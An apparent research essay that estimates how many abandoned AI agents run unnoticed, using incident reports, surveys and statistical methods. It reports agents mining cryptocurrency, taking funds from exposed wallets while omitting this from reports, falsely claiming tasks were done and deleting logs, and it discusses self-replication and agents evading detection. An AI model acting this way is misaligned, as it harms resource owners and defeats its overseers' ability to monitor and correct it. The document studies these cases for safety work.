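Automatic alarms can detect an agent's actions without identifying the agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, a model for agents, on Alibaba Cloud. The team held an urgent meeting after the cloud company's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder.

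The alerts recurred at irregular intervals. The team compared the alert times with the training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent had been running code. The agent had used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, although no task called for either. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how long the mining had gone on before the first alert.

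The team could explain the alert because it had detailed logs of everything the agent did and a reason to read them. A security department that got the same alert about an abandoned agent might also suspect an intruder, block the traffic and close the case. The agent would then keep doing whatever the firewall allowed.

An audit can find actions that trigger no alarm, but it may take months. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked a research model to get a cryptocurrency trading app running on a test network. The task needed a small fee in test tokens, which have little real value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model failed to get free tokens and wrote a program to check 362 wallets whose passwords were public. The model paid the fee from one of them and left this out of its final report. OpenAI found out 91 days later, on September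 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

The wallet's owner had lost almost nothing and had little reason to complain. The model's report to OpenAI's staff also gave no hint of a problem. *Agents of Chaos* similarly found that several agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't. An operator who reads only an agent's summaries may therefore notice less than the table of observers suggests. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover all model activity, with immediate alerts if a model goes online without permission, so it would probably catch a similar case much sooner today.

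### Bills

In one of the fastest cases, in May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobby network called DN42 rented five large servers from AWS. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that it ran up the $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The operator had to ask the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

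Larger organizations have missed much larger sums. In March 2026, attackers stole a model access key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and used $600,000 worth of credit over three weeks, or about $29,000 a day, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). The model's developer had given METR the credit for free, so METR had no bill to question. Its staff were also used to seeing odd errors because METR runs large tests that often produce them, as it explained in a statement quoted by The Stack.

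Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is roughly $12,000 a day.

These two cases give reason to doubt the earlier guess that somebody will probably call within a week about an agent that spends $5,000 a day. That guess seems reasonable for a person or a small company, but an organization that already spends heavily on AI could fail to notice the same amount for months. The METR case involved thieves and the Amazon project was official, so neither was an abandoned agent. But a finance department looking at the monthly total would have had the same difficulty noticing one.

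An unattended agent can destroy the evidence of what it did. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10, 2026, a coding agent from OpenAI turned a single request into 826 tasks and used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens before anyone noticed. The agent had no spending limit, triggered no alerts, and deleted most of its logs. If an abandoned agent deleted its logs, an investigator might be able to reconstruct its spending from the bills, but not what it had done or when its operator last checked on it.

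### Surveys and counts

Incident reports cover only agents that drew attention, so a count of ownerless agents would be more useful. The available figures don't provide one. For example, Cross's article on OpenAI's investigation cites a 2026 survey by ArmorCode, a security software company, in which 86 percent of security leaders claimed to have a complete inventory of their AI.

That is hard to reconcile with the Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 82 percent of respondents had discovered unknown agents within the past year. However, the surveys asked different people different questions, and an inventory of AI may list models and products without listing every agent that employees have built. A respondent could also have discovered an unknown agent earlier in the year and since come to believe that the list was complete. Security companies had a commercial interest in both surveys.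 A manager's confidence in a list is also weak evidence that it is complete, and the companies in the server audits might have been equally confident about their lists of servers.

Registration figures can overstate the number of running agents, because they can include agents that have stopped. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. Some owners may have soon lost interest, and some agents may have soon stopped running. The number of abandoned agents still running could be anywhere from almost none to a large share of the 2.6 million.

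### Why the incidents can't give a rate

The table puts the cases with usable information in order of how long it took somebody to notice:

| Case | Who noticed first | Time from first known act | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent's loop | Not reported | Under an hour | A financial company |
| DN42 scan | Apparently the operator | About a day | An operator who had set no spending limit |
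| AI Village emails | Recipients | Probably a few days at most | Sage, which ran the agents in public |
| OpenAI agents on a wiki | A moderator | At least 8 days, and 29 until the editing stopped | OpenAI, apparently unaware at first |
| Stolen METR key | METR | About 3 weeks | Thieves, using METR's account |
| Test wallet | OpenAI's auditors | 91 days | OpenAI, which reviewed the run later |
| Amazon coding project | Not reported | Nearly 5 months | Amazon |
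| ROME's mining | A cloud company's firewall | Not reported | The training team |

The order fits the earlier argument about activity. People noticed quickly when an agent broke something, annoyed many strangers or ran up a bill its owner couldn't afford. They took longest when the spending didn't stand out or the victim had lost almost nothing. With only eight cases, though, this is a weak test.

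None of the operators in the table had left permanently, so when somebody noticed a bill or read a complaint, a person or company could act on it. In most rows, an abandoned agent would probably have gone unnoticed for longer, especially where the organization paying for the agent found the problem itself. The moderator and the email recipients might have noticed an abandoned agent just as quickly, but no operator would have been there to act on their complaints.

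Someone also had to notice these cases and then choose to publish them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much the choice to publish matters. Of its 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models' testing and behavior. Anthropic may account for so many because it describes its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the count doesn't establish that its models cause most incidents. From its own tests, METR included only the cheating incidents it found most interesting.

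OpenAI's public list of misalignment incidents had 19 entries in October 2026. Dividing 19 by the number of agents OpenAI runs would give a rate of published incidents, which could rise simply because the company looked harder. An agent abandoned in 2025 that still sends a correct sales report every morning would not appear on the list.

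## Calculating a base rate, step by step

Published incidents don't show how common abandoned agents are. Anyone who wants a base rate, meaning the number or share of agents running abandoned and unnoticed at a given moment, has to build it from other estimates:

1. Define which agents to count.
2. Estimate how many of them there are.
3. Estimate what share of them people abandon each year.
4. Choose distributions for the time until somebody notices an abandoned agent and for the time until it stops unnoticed.
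5. Multiply the number of abandonments per year by the mean time, in years, that an abandoned agent runs unnoticed. This gives the stock.
6. Change each input in turn and see how far the answer moves.

In an invented example, one million agents run persistently and people abandon 5 percent of them each year, which is 50,000 agents, or about 137 a day.

### Which agents to count, and how many there are

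A persistent agent is one that will act again without a person starting it, because it runs on a schedule or waits for events such as incoming email. A coding assistant that works only while its user has the program open doesn't qualify, since it can't keep running after the user abandons it. Each standing job counts as one agent, however many times it restarts.

The definition can greatly change the count, as Moltbook shows. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports over 1.5 million registered agents on the network, but only about 185,000, or 12 percent, posted or commented during data collection. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first twelve days, the median account's first and last visible acts were two and a half minutes apart. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) started with 181,946 accounts and kept those that acted at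 regular intervals, as a program on a timer does, and produced enough text to measure from week to week. That left 30,076, about 2 percent of the 1.5 million registrations.

A test for regular timing may also reject some real agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 busiest Moltbook accounts still active in March. Ninety-nine of them acted at irregular intervals, in bursts far too fast for a person. But it measured regularity differently from the other study, so its result doesn't show how many agents that study missed.

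For companies, the best-known count comes from a survey of 750 technology executives by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the survey's estimate of 7.24 million agents at large American and British firms. About 2.45 million of them were "fully autonomous", meaning they could decide and act without approval. An agent that meets this definition may still run only when somebody starts it.

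Gravitee's previous survey, from December 2025, produced an estimate of three million agents. According to longform.social, this was an extrapolation to about 85,000 businesses with at least 250 employees. That is about 35 agents per business, so a few respondents with thousands of agents each could have raised the total a great deal. If Gravitee used the same number of businesses in June, the average rose to 85. Some of that growth is surely real, but some may come from surveying different people.

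Surveys of large firms leave out agents that individuals run at home. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March 2026. Each could run scheduled tasks, but the count doesn't show how many ever had any, and it would miss installations behind a firewall.

One million is a reasonable round number given this evidence, and so are 200,000 and five million.

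### How many agents people abandon

No published study measures the yearly share of agents that people abandon, and several figures that appear to measure it measure something else. Gravitee (2026) reports that 47 percent of agents are not actively monitored or secured, but an agent that no security tool monitors may still have an owner who reads its output every day. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the company Token Security found that 65.4 percent of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since their creation, though their access credentials still worked. Those chatbots are a security risk, but they are idle, so they don't count as agents running unattended.

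Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed Ollama machines and recorded which version of the software each was running. For each of five security flaws, they tracked the machines whose versions were older than the fix. By the end of the study, between 30 and 65 percent of these had disappeared and at most 2.9 percent had upgraded. Most of the rest were still running the old software. Many owners evidently don't update the software after setting up a model, but they may still use the model every day.

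We can also estimate the share from its parts. Suppose 20 percent of agents lose their owner each year because the owner leaves or loses interest, half of those don't get a new owner, and half of the ownerless ones keep running. Multiplying the three gives 5 percent. These inputs are invented too, but a company could measure them. It could count the owners who left from personnel records, then check a sample of their agents to see how many had a new owner and how many were still running.

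### Two ways for an unnoticed run to end

An abandoned agent's unnoticed run ends when somebody able to stop it learns about it, or when it runs out of money, loses a key or crashes first. Statisticians call these competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents anyone from observing the other. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models*, a paper on survival analysis in medicine, states that the hazards of competing risks add up, which is the same rule that applies to bills, complaints and reviews.

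Suppose that noticing would take 30 days on average if nothing else could end the run, and that stopping unnoticed would take 60. If both hazards are constant and independent, the total hazard per day is

1/30 + 1/60 = 1/20,

so an abandoned agent runs unnoticed for 20 days on average. The stock is 50,000 × 20/365, or about 2,740 agents.

Noticing accounts for 1/30 out of a total hazard of 1/20, so two thirds of runs end that way. The chance that somebody has noticed the agent by day t is

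F(t) = (2/3) × (1 − exp(−t/20)).

| Days since abandonment | Noticed | Stopped unnoticed | Still running unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% | 61% |
| 20 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| 60 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

By day 60, 37 percent of the agents are still unnoticed, but most of those have already stopped, so it would be a mistake to count them all as still running. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns about the same mistake in medicine, where patients who have not had the event under study may have had a different one.

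Averaging how long noticed agents had gone unnoticed would give 20 days, even though noticing takes 30 days on average when nothing interrupts it. The agents that would have taken longest to notice tend to stop before anyone notices them, so the average leaves them out. Ignoring the stops and using the 30-day mean alone would overstate the share of agents noticed by day 60, giving 86 percent instead of the 63 percent in the table.

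We have to assume that the two hazards are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains why data of this kind can't test this assumption. Once a patient has died of one cause, nobody can observe when another would have killed them. Similarly, if an agent runs out of money in its second week, nobody can observe when someone would otherwise have noticed it.

The 30-day and 60-day figures are judgments. Moltbook provides a little evidence that agents often stop early. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the network for 40 days, and by the end 92.7 percent of the agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days. Some owners presumably switched their agents off on purpose, and some of the silent agents may have been busy elsewhere. But this result suggests that a large share of abandoned agents would not last long.

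The 2,740 agents are only those running unnoticed. If companies take another ten days to switch an agent off after noticing it, about 900 more are running at any moment, which brings the total number of abandoned agents still running to about 3,650.

### Why the mean sets the stock

Constant hazards that are the same for every agent leave out the differences between, say, an agent on a prepaid card and one whose account refills automatically. A mixture allows for them. Suppose that 70 percent of abandoned agents run unnoticed for a mean of ten days and 30 percent for a mean of 400, with exponential durations in each group. The longer mean is close to the 393-day average that Mandiant reported for BRICKSTORM intrusions. The mean for all agents is

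0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 400 = 127 days,

and the stock is 50,000 × 127/365, or about 17,400. That is more than six times the earlier figure, although the number of agents and the abandonment rate are the same.

Multiplying by the median, which is only about 12 days, would give a stock of about 1,660, too low by a factor of ten. The mean is the right figure because an agent adds one to the count on every day it runs. If seven of ten abandoned agents run for exactly ten days and the other three for exactly 400, they run for 1,270 days in total, and the three long cases account for 1,200 of those. The median depends on the agents in the middle, so it hardly changes when the longest-running ones last longer. If the mean of the long group doubled to 800 days, the median would rise from 12.1 to 12.3 days, but the stock would nearly double to 33,800.

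Xu and colleagues' scans show the same thing in real data. Over 362 days, they found 152,137 internet addresses, an average of 420 new ones a day. The median address appeared on five days and about a quarter appeared on only one, but a tenth appeared on 90 or more. There were about 4.8 million daily sightings in total, so the mean was about 32 days. Multiplying 420 by the median gives 2,100 addresses online at once, while multiplying by the mean gives about 13,250, which is what the scans found on an average day. The second result has to match because both figures come from the same sightings, but someone who had only the number of new addresses and used the median would have estimated about a sixth of the observed number.

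The study also gives a higher figure for arrivals, 775 a day. Dividing the average stock by 775 gives a mean duration of 17 days instead of 32. The higher figure probably includes addresses that had dropped out and come back, so 17 days would be the average length of an unbroken appearance. An estimate of the stock must use arrivals and durations that count returning machines in the same way.

These are the lifetimes that SentinelLABS did not publish for exposed Ollama machines. They don't show whether anyone was looking after the machines, so Conficker is still the better guide to how long a forgotten computer keeps working.

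Using a two-year mean from idle servers would instead give 50,000 × 2, or 100,000 abandoned agents. The server audits support "more than a year" better than two years, and only for machines with a replacement cycle. With a stock of 100,000, it also matters whether the original million included agents that were already abandoned. If it did, people could newly abandon only the remaining agents, and the stock would settle at about 91,000.

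### Weighing several reference classes

The choice between 20 days, 127 days and two years is mostly a choice of reference class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference-class forecasting, a method developed from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. To estimate a new project's cost, a forecaster finds similar past projects, works out the distribution of their costs, and places the new project in that distribution, without trying to predict each thing that might go wrong.

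The method gives little help with the first step, choosing a reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) points out that Kahneman and Tversky's only general rule was to use similar cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that finding the right class takes "both art and science".

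For company sales, forecasters can at least test their choices. The 2024 paper tried several algorithms for picking similar companies and checked the resulting forecasts against records from 1950 to 2019. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) also found evidence, in a study of private-equity investment decisions, that a broad class is better than a few memorable cases. That is a reason not to base an estimate on Knight Capital or the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer just because people remember them.

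The same event belongs to many classes, and each gives it a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. An abandoned agent that emails customers, for example, is a piece of neglected software, an unwanted account on a company's systems and a source of junk mail. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because a forecaster can choose whichever method is calibrated on the cases of interest, meaning that its predicted probabilities match, on average, how often the events happen.

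That is good advice for someone with a long record of cases. The paper derives a limit on how often a bad method will look good by luck. If a method's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than five points. Nobody has records of 200 abandoned agents with known start and end dates. Only eight agent incidents had usable information, and for a sample of that size the same formula gives a limit of 91 percent, which is almost no protection against a bad method.

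#### Sorting the classes before weighting them

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they add patients from older studies to a small new trial. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (Pan, 2026) recommends first comparing how each outside source collected its data with what the new trial is meant to measure. The researcher then uses the source as it is, repairs it or leaves it out. The researcher should wait until after this step to weight the source by how well its results agree with the new trial's.

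Server audits fail this check as a source of durations because they recorded no start dates. The Mozi data fails because it counts reinfections as new cases. A researcher could fix the Conficker data if they had a separate count of new infections. Mandiant's data on intrusions has usable dates but leaves out undiscovered cases.

Pan tested the procedure in simulations. In one, the older data had a flaw in how outcomes were recorded, but the results happened to look just like those from a sound source, so a method that weighted sources only by agreement treated the two alike. When Pan simply pooled the flawed data with the new, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 60.8 percent of the time. Weighting by agreement raised this to 91.8 percent but left a bias of nearly five percentage points.

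The first collection of abandoned agents will include only those that somebody found, just as Mandiant's collection includes only cases that somebody found. The two collections might agree closely because both leave out the longest cases.

#### Updating the weights

Once the unsuitable classes are gone, each remaining one gets a starting weight. New cases then change the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the new case under that class.

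*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) uses this rule to decide how much a new experiment should rely on earlier ones. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson used it to forecast when AI would match people at nearly all mental tasks. Davidson gave several models starting weights by intuition, then reduced the weights of those that had given such AI a higher chance of arriving by 2020, because it had not arrived by then.

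Suppose an agent from the invented mixture is still running unnoticed 60 days after it was abandoned. The chance of lasting that long is exp(−6), or 0.25 percent, in the ten-day group and exp(−0.15), or 86 percent, in the 400-day group. With starting weights of 70 and 30 percent, Bayes' rule gives a 99.3 percent chance that this agent belongs to the 400-day group.

This doesn't mean that 99.3 percent of all abandoned agents do. The original shares might rest on evidence equivalent to about ten known cases, seven short and three long. Adding the new case changes the shares to about 64 percent short and 36 percent long. The mean rises from 127 to 152 days, and the stock from 17,400 to about 20,800.

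The assumption that all agents behave like a single class is hard to defend, because some stop within days when a card expires and others have keys that never expire. If a forecaster did assume this and was unsure only which class it was, the 99.3 percent would apply to every agent, and this one case would raise the estimated stock to about 54,400.

The update also assumes that the company tracked its abandoned agents from the start. If it had found this one by searching for agents that were still running, a long case would have been likely anyway because of length bias, so the shares should change less.

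A forecaster can add more classes in the same way. For example, they could move 10 percentage points from the 400-day group to a class based on Conficker, with a mean of two years. This would raise the overall mean to 160 days and the stock to about 21,900.

### How far the answer can move

Davidson published low, central and high estimates, said that many of the inputs were subjective, and encouraged readers to try their own. An estimate of abandoned agents needs the same treatment. The ranges below are judgments, and each row changes one input while the others stay at their central values:

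| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting stock | Basis in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent agents | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 3,480 to 87,000 | Surveys and scans that use other definitions |
| Share abandoned per year | 1% | 5% | 25% | 3,480 to 87,000 | Almost entirely judgment |
| Mean time running unnoticed | 20 days | 127 days | 2 years | 2,740 to 100,000 | Other kinds of software, and a few agent incidents |

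The stock is about 110 if all three inputs are at their low values, and 2.5 million, or half of all persistent agents, if all are at their high values. Both results are unlikely because each requires three large errors in the same direction.

A more useful range treats each input as having a 90 percent chance of lying between its low and high values, with unrelated errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The inputs can then be wrong by factors of about five, five and six in either direction. The combined factor is

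exp(√((ln 5)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 6)²)) ≈ 18.

This gives a 90 percent range from about 1,000 to about 310,000 abandoned agents, around a central estimate of 17,400.

Even if researchers established that the mean duration was exactly 127 days, the other two inputs would still leave the stock uncertain by a factor of almost ten either way. The yearly share abandoned is probably the best input to study first, because there is so little evidence about it and a company can measure its own share from records it already has.

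### Estimating the total from two lists

A company can also estimate how many abandoned agents are still running without knowing how often it abandons them or how long they last. Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals, estimates a population's size from the overlap between two incomplete lists. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* describes its use with groups of people who are hard to count. Researchers hand out something memorable, such as a brightly colored bracelet, then survey people in the group and ask whether they received one. The share who did is roughly the share of the whole group that the handout reached.

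Suppose a company's finance department goes through unexplained charges and finds 200 abandoned agents. Its security team separately reviews access keys and finds 150, of which 30 are also on the finance list. Finance therefore found 20 percent of the agents on the security list. If it found 20 percent of all abandoned agents, there must be about 1,000 of them. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula:

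total = first list × second list / number on both = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two lists together name 320 different agents, so about 680 are on neither.

The result is sensitive to the overlap, which is the smallest of the three numbers. With 20 agents in common the total would be 1,500, and with 40 it would be 750. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula:

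(200 + 1) × (150 + 1) / (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 978.

The usual 95 percent interval around that figure runs from about 700 to 1,260. It accounts only for chance in which agents were found, not for errors in the method's assumptions.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, that every abandoned agent is equally likely to appear on a given list, that the population doesn't change between searches, and that the company can tell when two entries refer to the same agent. The French study easily met the assumption of an unchanging population because the people it counted had died. Abandoned agents start and stop constantly, so finance and security should search in the same week. They also need a common way to identify agents, since a bill may show only an account number and a key review may show only a username.

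The estimate will be too low if agents on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. The review strongly recommends using at least three lists, because you can't test whether two lists are independent using only those two.

A total like this is more informative if the company also knows how many agents it abandons each week. If it has about 1,000 abandoned agents running and its records suggest that it abandons 50 a week, each runs for about 20 weeks on average. This estimate would come from the company's own agents rather than from data on servers or worms.

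## Where the estimate fails and how it could be tested

The central estimate of 17,400 abandoned agents is based mostly on cases that somebody found. The agents that nobody finds run the longest, so leaving them out can distort the estimate more than any other error.

### The tail nobody has seen

Suppose that 99 percent of abandoned agents run unnoticed for 20 days on average and the other 1 percent for ten years, or 3,650 days. The mean is

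0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 3,650 ≈ 56 days,

nearly three times what it would be without the ten-year cases. With 50,000 abandonments a year, the stock would eventually rise from about 2,740 to about 7,700, and 65 percent of those agents would be ten-year cases.

A three-month study of newly abandoned agents would show little difference. If every duration came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, 1.1 percent of the agents would still be unnoticed after 90 days. With the ten-year group included, 2.1 percent would be. In a study of 200 agents, about four would still be unnoticed instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

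A much larger study could establish that 2.1 percent remain, but not how long they will last. If the slow group lasts one year instead of ten, the overall mean is only 23 days, but the data from the first three months are identical.

Medical researchers have this problem when a treatment cures some patients. They often use a "cure model", which splits the patients into two groups:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t).

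Here p is the share who will eventually relapse, and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that one of them hasn't yet done so by time t. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that if a study is too short, nobody can tell a cured patient from one who will relapse later. In their example, a leukemia trial that lasted more than seven years, the full curve ends in a long flat stretch, but it was still falling when they cut the data off after one year. They also cite an analysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

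One check they describe divides Sᵤ by S at the end of the study and requires a result below 0.05. For the invented agents, the result is 0.53 after 90 days and takes about 150 days to fall below 0.05. The check also requires the cured group to exceed 2.5 percent of the total, so it would reject a cure model for a slow group of 1 percent no matter how long the study lasted.

Data on detected cases alone are worse, because they don't show how many agents remain undetected. Statisticians call such data right-truncated. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* gives the example of people who caught AIDS from blood transfusions, where researchers could identify only those who fell ill before the study ended. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, warn that such samples are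 biased towards short times and may not be enough to determine the full distribution.

To see why, let F(t) be the share of all abandoned agents that somebody has noticed by day t. A list of agents noticed within 90 days gives only the ratio F(t)/F(90). If the list has 100 agents and people noticed 60 of them in the first ten days, F(10)/F(90) is 0.6. The ratio would be the same whether companies had abandoned 100 agents and found every one, or had abandoned 1,000 and 900 were still running unnoticed. Estimating the number of unnoticed agents therefore requires data from outside the list.

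### Lists that miss the same agents

Capture-recapture estimates how many agents are on neither of two lists, but it misses agents that could not have appeared on either. In the invented example, a company's finance and security lists implied a total of about 1,000 agents. If employees had started another 1,000 on personal accounts, which appear on no company bill and use no key that the security team reviews, both lists and their overlap would stay the same. The estimate would still be about 1,000, when the true total was about 2,000.

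Adding lists helps only if they can include different agents. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for these estimates, explains that nobody can identify the total without an assumption limiting how the lists depend on each other. Assuming that every case is equally easy to find may bias the estimate "in arbitrary ways", according to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024).

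Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show how severe this can be. If an agent has probability p of appearing on at least one list, each one found stands for 1/p agents like it. An agent with a 50 percent chance stands for two, while one with a 0.1 percent chance stands for 1,000, so finding just one of the latter by luck can add 1,000 to the estimated total. Very different hidden populations can also fit the same lists equally well.

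They suggest estimating only the "observable" population, meaning the cases whose chance of being on a list exceeds some threshold. The company could then report about 1,000 abandoned agents of the kinds that can appear on its lists, and admit that it has no figure for agents on personal accounts.

### Growth and mass abandonment

Multiplying inflow by mean duration works only if inflow has been steady for as long as the longest cases last. Gravitee's estimate of the number of agents at large firms more than doubled in about six months, so steady inflow is a poor assumption.

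If abandonments double every year, the agents still running from a year ago come from a group half the size of today's. For a group with exponential durations and a mean of m days, the formula should use

1 / (1/m + g)

in place of m, where g is the daily growth rate, or ln 2/365 if the inflow doubles each year. In the invented mixture of 10-day and 400-day agents, this cuts the mean from 127 to 75 days and the stock from 17,400 to about 10,300. Growth also reduces the effect of the ten-year cases on today's stock. Agents of this kind have existed for only a few years, so some ten-year cases may be under way, but none can have finished.

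Growth, though, makes the durations seen so far look shorter, so the unseen tail is harder to study. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in epidemics. The hazards can also change within months, as when OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the test-wallet incident.

When a company closes, all its agents lose their operators at once. They probably share a cloud account, and they all stop when somebody closes it. Five hundred such agents give 500 durations but only one independent observation. Suppose a researcher has durations for 1,000 agents, 50 from each of 20 closed companies. The standard error of the mean would be about 3 percent if the durations were independent and exponential, but about 22 percent if every agent in a company stopped on the same day.

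The same clustering affects capture-recapture. If the 30 agents on both of the company's lists all belonged to one team, a single decision by that team about how to pay for them could have produced the whole overlap. The interval of 700 to 1,260 would then be far too narrow.

### Agents that copy themselves

Calculating a base rate requires counting agents, and copying makes it unclear what counts as one agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself, including its model, on other machines without human supervision.

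*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies with conflicting evidence on whether models are close to being able to self-replicate. Neither showed an agent sustaining replication through realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection. Newer models are more capable. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic. They expect small models may be able to do it on cheap household devices within months. The copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises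 making systems harder to spread through and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

Suppose each running copy is noticed or stops at a rate of h per day and makes new copies at a rate of b per day. As long as b is smaller than h, the stock settles at

stock = inflow / (h − b).

With 137 abandonments a day and h = 0.05, the stock is 2,740 if nothing copies itself. If b is 0.04, the stock is 13,700. If b is larger than h, the number of copies keeps growing and no steady stock exists.

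One abandoned agent that doubled every five days would become about 4,100 agents in 60 days. Counting standing jobs, which works well for an agent that keeps restarting, would still give a count of one. An investigator studying how often people lose control of an agent needs that count, but someone cleaning infected machines needs the total number of copies. As with the Mozi botnet, the lifetime of one copy is also a poor guide to how long the program survives.

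An agent that emails a sales total every morning has no obvious reason to copy itself, so this probably affects few forgotten agents today.

### Agents that avoid notice

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates propensity, whether a system tries to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed. It also notes that in 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate class of threat. Concealment also depends on propensity and capability. The yearly share of agents that people abandon depends on staff turnover and poor record-keeping, which are not evidence of either.

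Discovery hazards measured on forgotten agents also wouldn't apply to agents that were trying to stay hidden. A forgotten agent leaves a bill in the accounts whether or not anyone reads it, and it doesn't respond to the risk of discovery. An agent that was trying to stay hidden would avoid the checks most likely to expose it.

How long accidentally neglected agents go unnoticed provides neither a base rate nor a safe lower limit for agents that deliberately hide, because hiding may require conspicuous acts that could expose an agent sooner, such as breaking into a computer to get somewhere to run. Companies typically find network intruders within 14 days, even though the intruders try to hide, while Conficker infections lasted for years with nobody directing them.

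Published incidents can't fill the gap, because even public traces can go unreported for months. In September 2026, *collusion.wiki's Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts on the wiki that OpenAI's agents had edited. Most of the posts were from May and June. Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported at least 12 more websites. Any figure would also go out of date quickly. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR as expecting that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

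### Planting agents and timing the search

For ordinary neglect, researchers could plant harmless agents and measure how long people take to notice them. Biologists do something similar when they count birds and bats killed by wind turbines. Searchers overlook some carcasses and scavengers remove others, so the biologists put out carcasses of their own and record what happens to them.

In *Estimating Bat and Bird Mortality Occurring at Wind Energy Turbines*, researchers placed 630 mouse carcasses and 32 bat carcasses under 30 turbines and checked them daily for up to 14 days. Separate trials measured how many planted items a searcher found. An abandoned agent's unnoticed run can also end in two ways. The agent can stop by itself, much as a scavenger can carry off a carcass before a searcher finds it, or somebody can find the agent.

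*Game bird carcasses are less persistent than raptor carcasses* explains that biologists estimate total deaths by multiplying the separate chances together and dividing the number of carcasses found by the result. If 60 percent of carcasses last until the next search and searchers find half of those, the overall chance is 30 percent, so ten finds imply about 33 deaths. If the overall chance were 3 percent, ten finds would imply about 333 deaths, and a small error in the 3 percent would greatly change the total.

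A company could plant agents that read a public weather page every night and save a summary, or that send an internal report to people who have agreed to receive test messages. Each agent would have a spending limit and a researcher who could stop it. The researcher would also pay its bills and renew its keys, so that few runs ended before anyone could notice them.

During a trial, the people who might find the agents shouldn't know where they are. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Ultrasonic Acoustic Deterrent for Reducing Bat Fatalities*, searchers didn't know at which turbines researchers had placed carcasses, or how many. In *Developing an efficient protocol for monitoring eagle fatalities at wind energy facilities*, searchers knew their detection rate was being tested, which may have made them look harder. A company could ask its staff to consent to a trial sometime during the year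 without telling them the dates or places, though this would probably still make them a little more watchful than usual.

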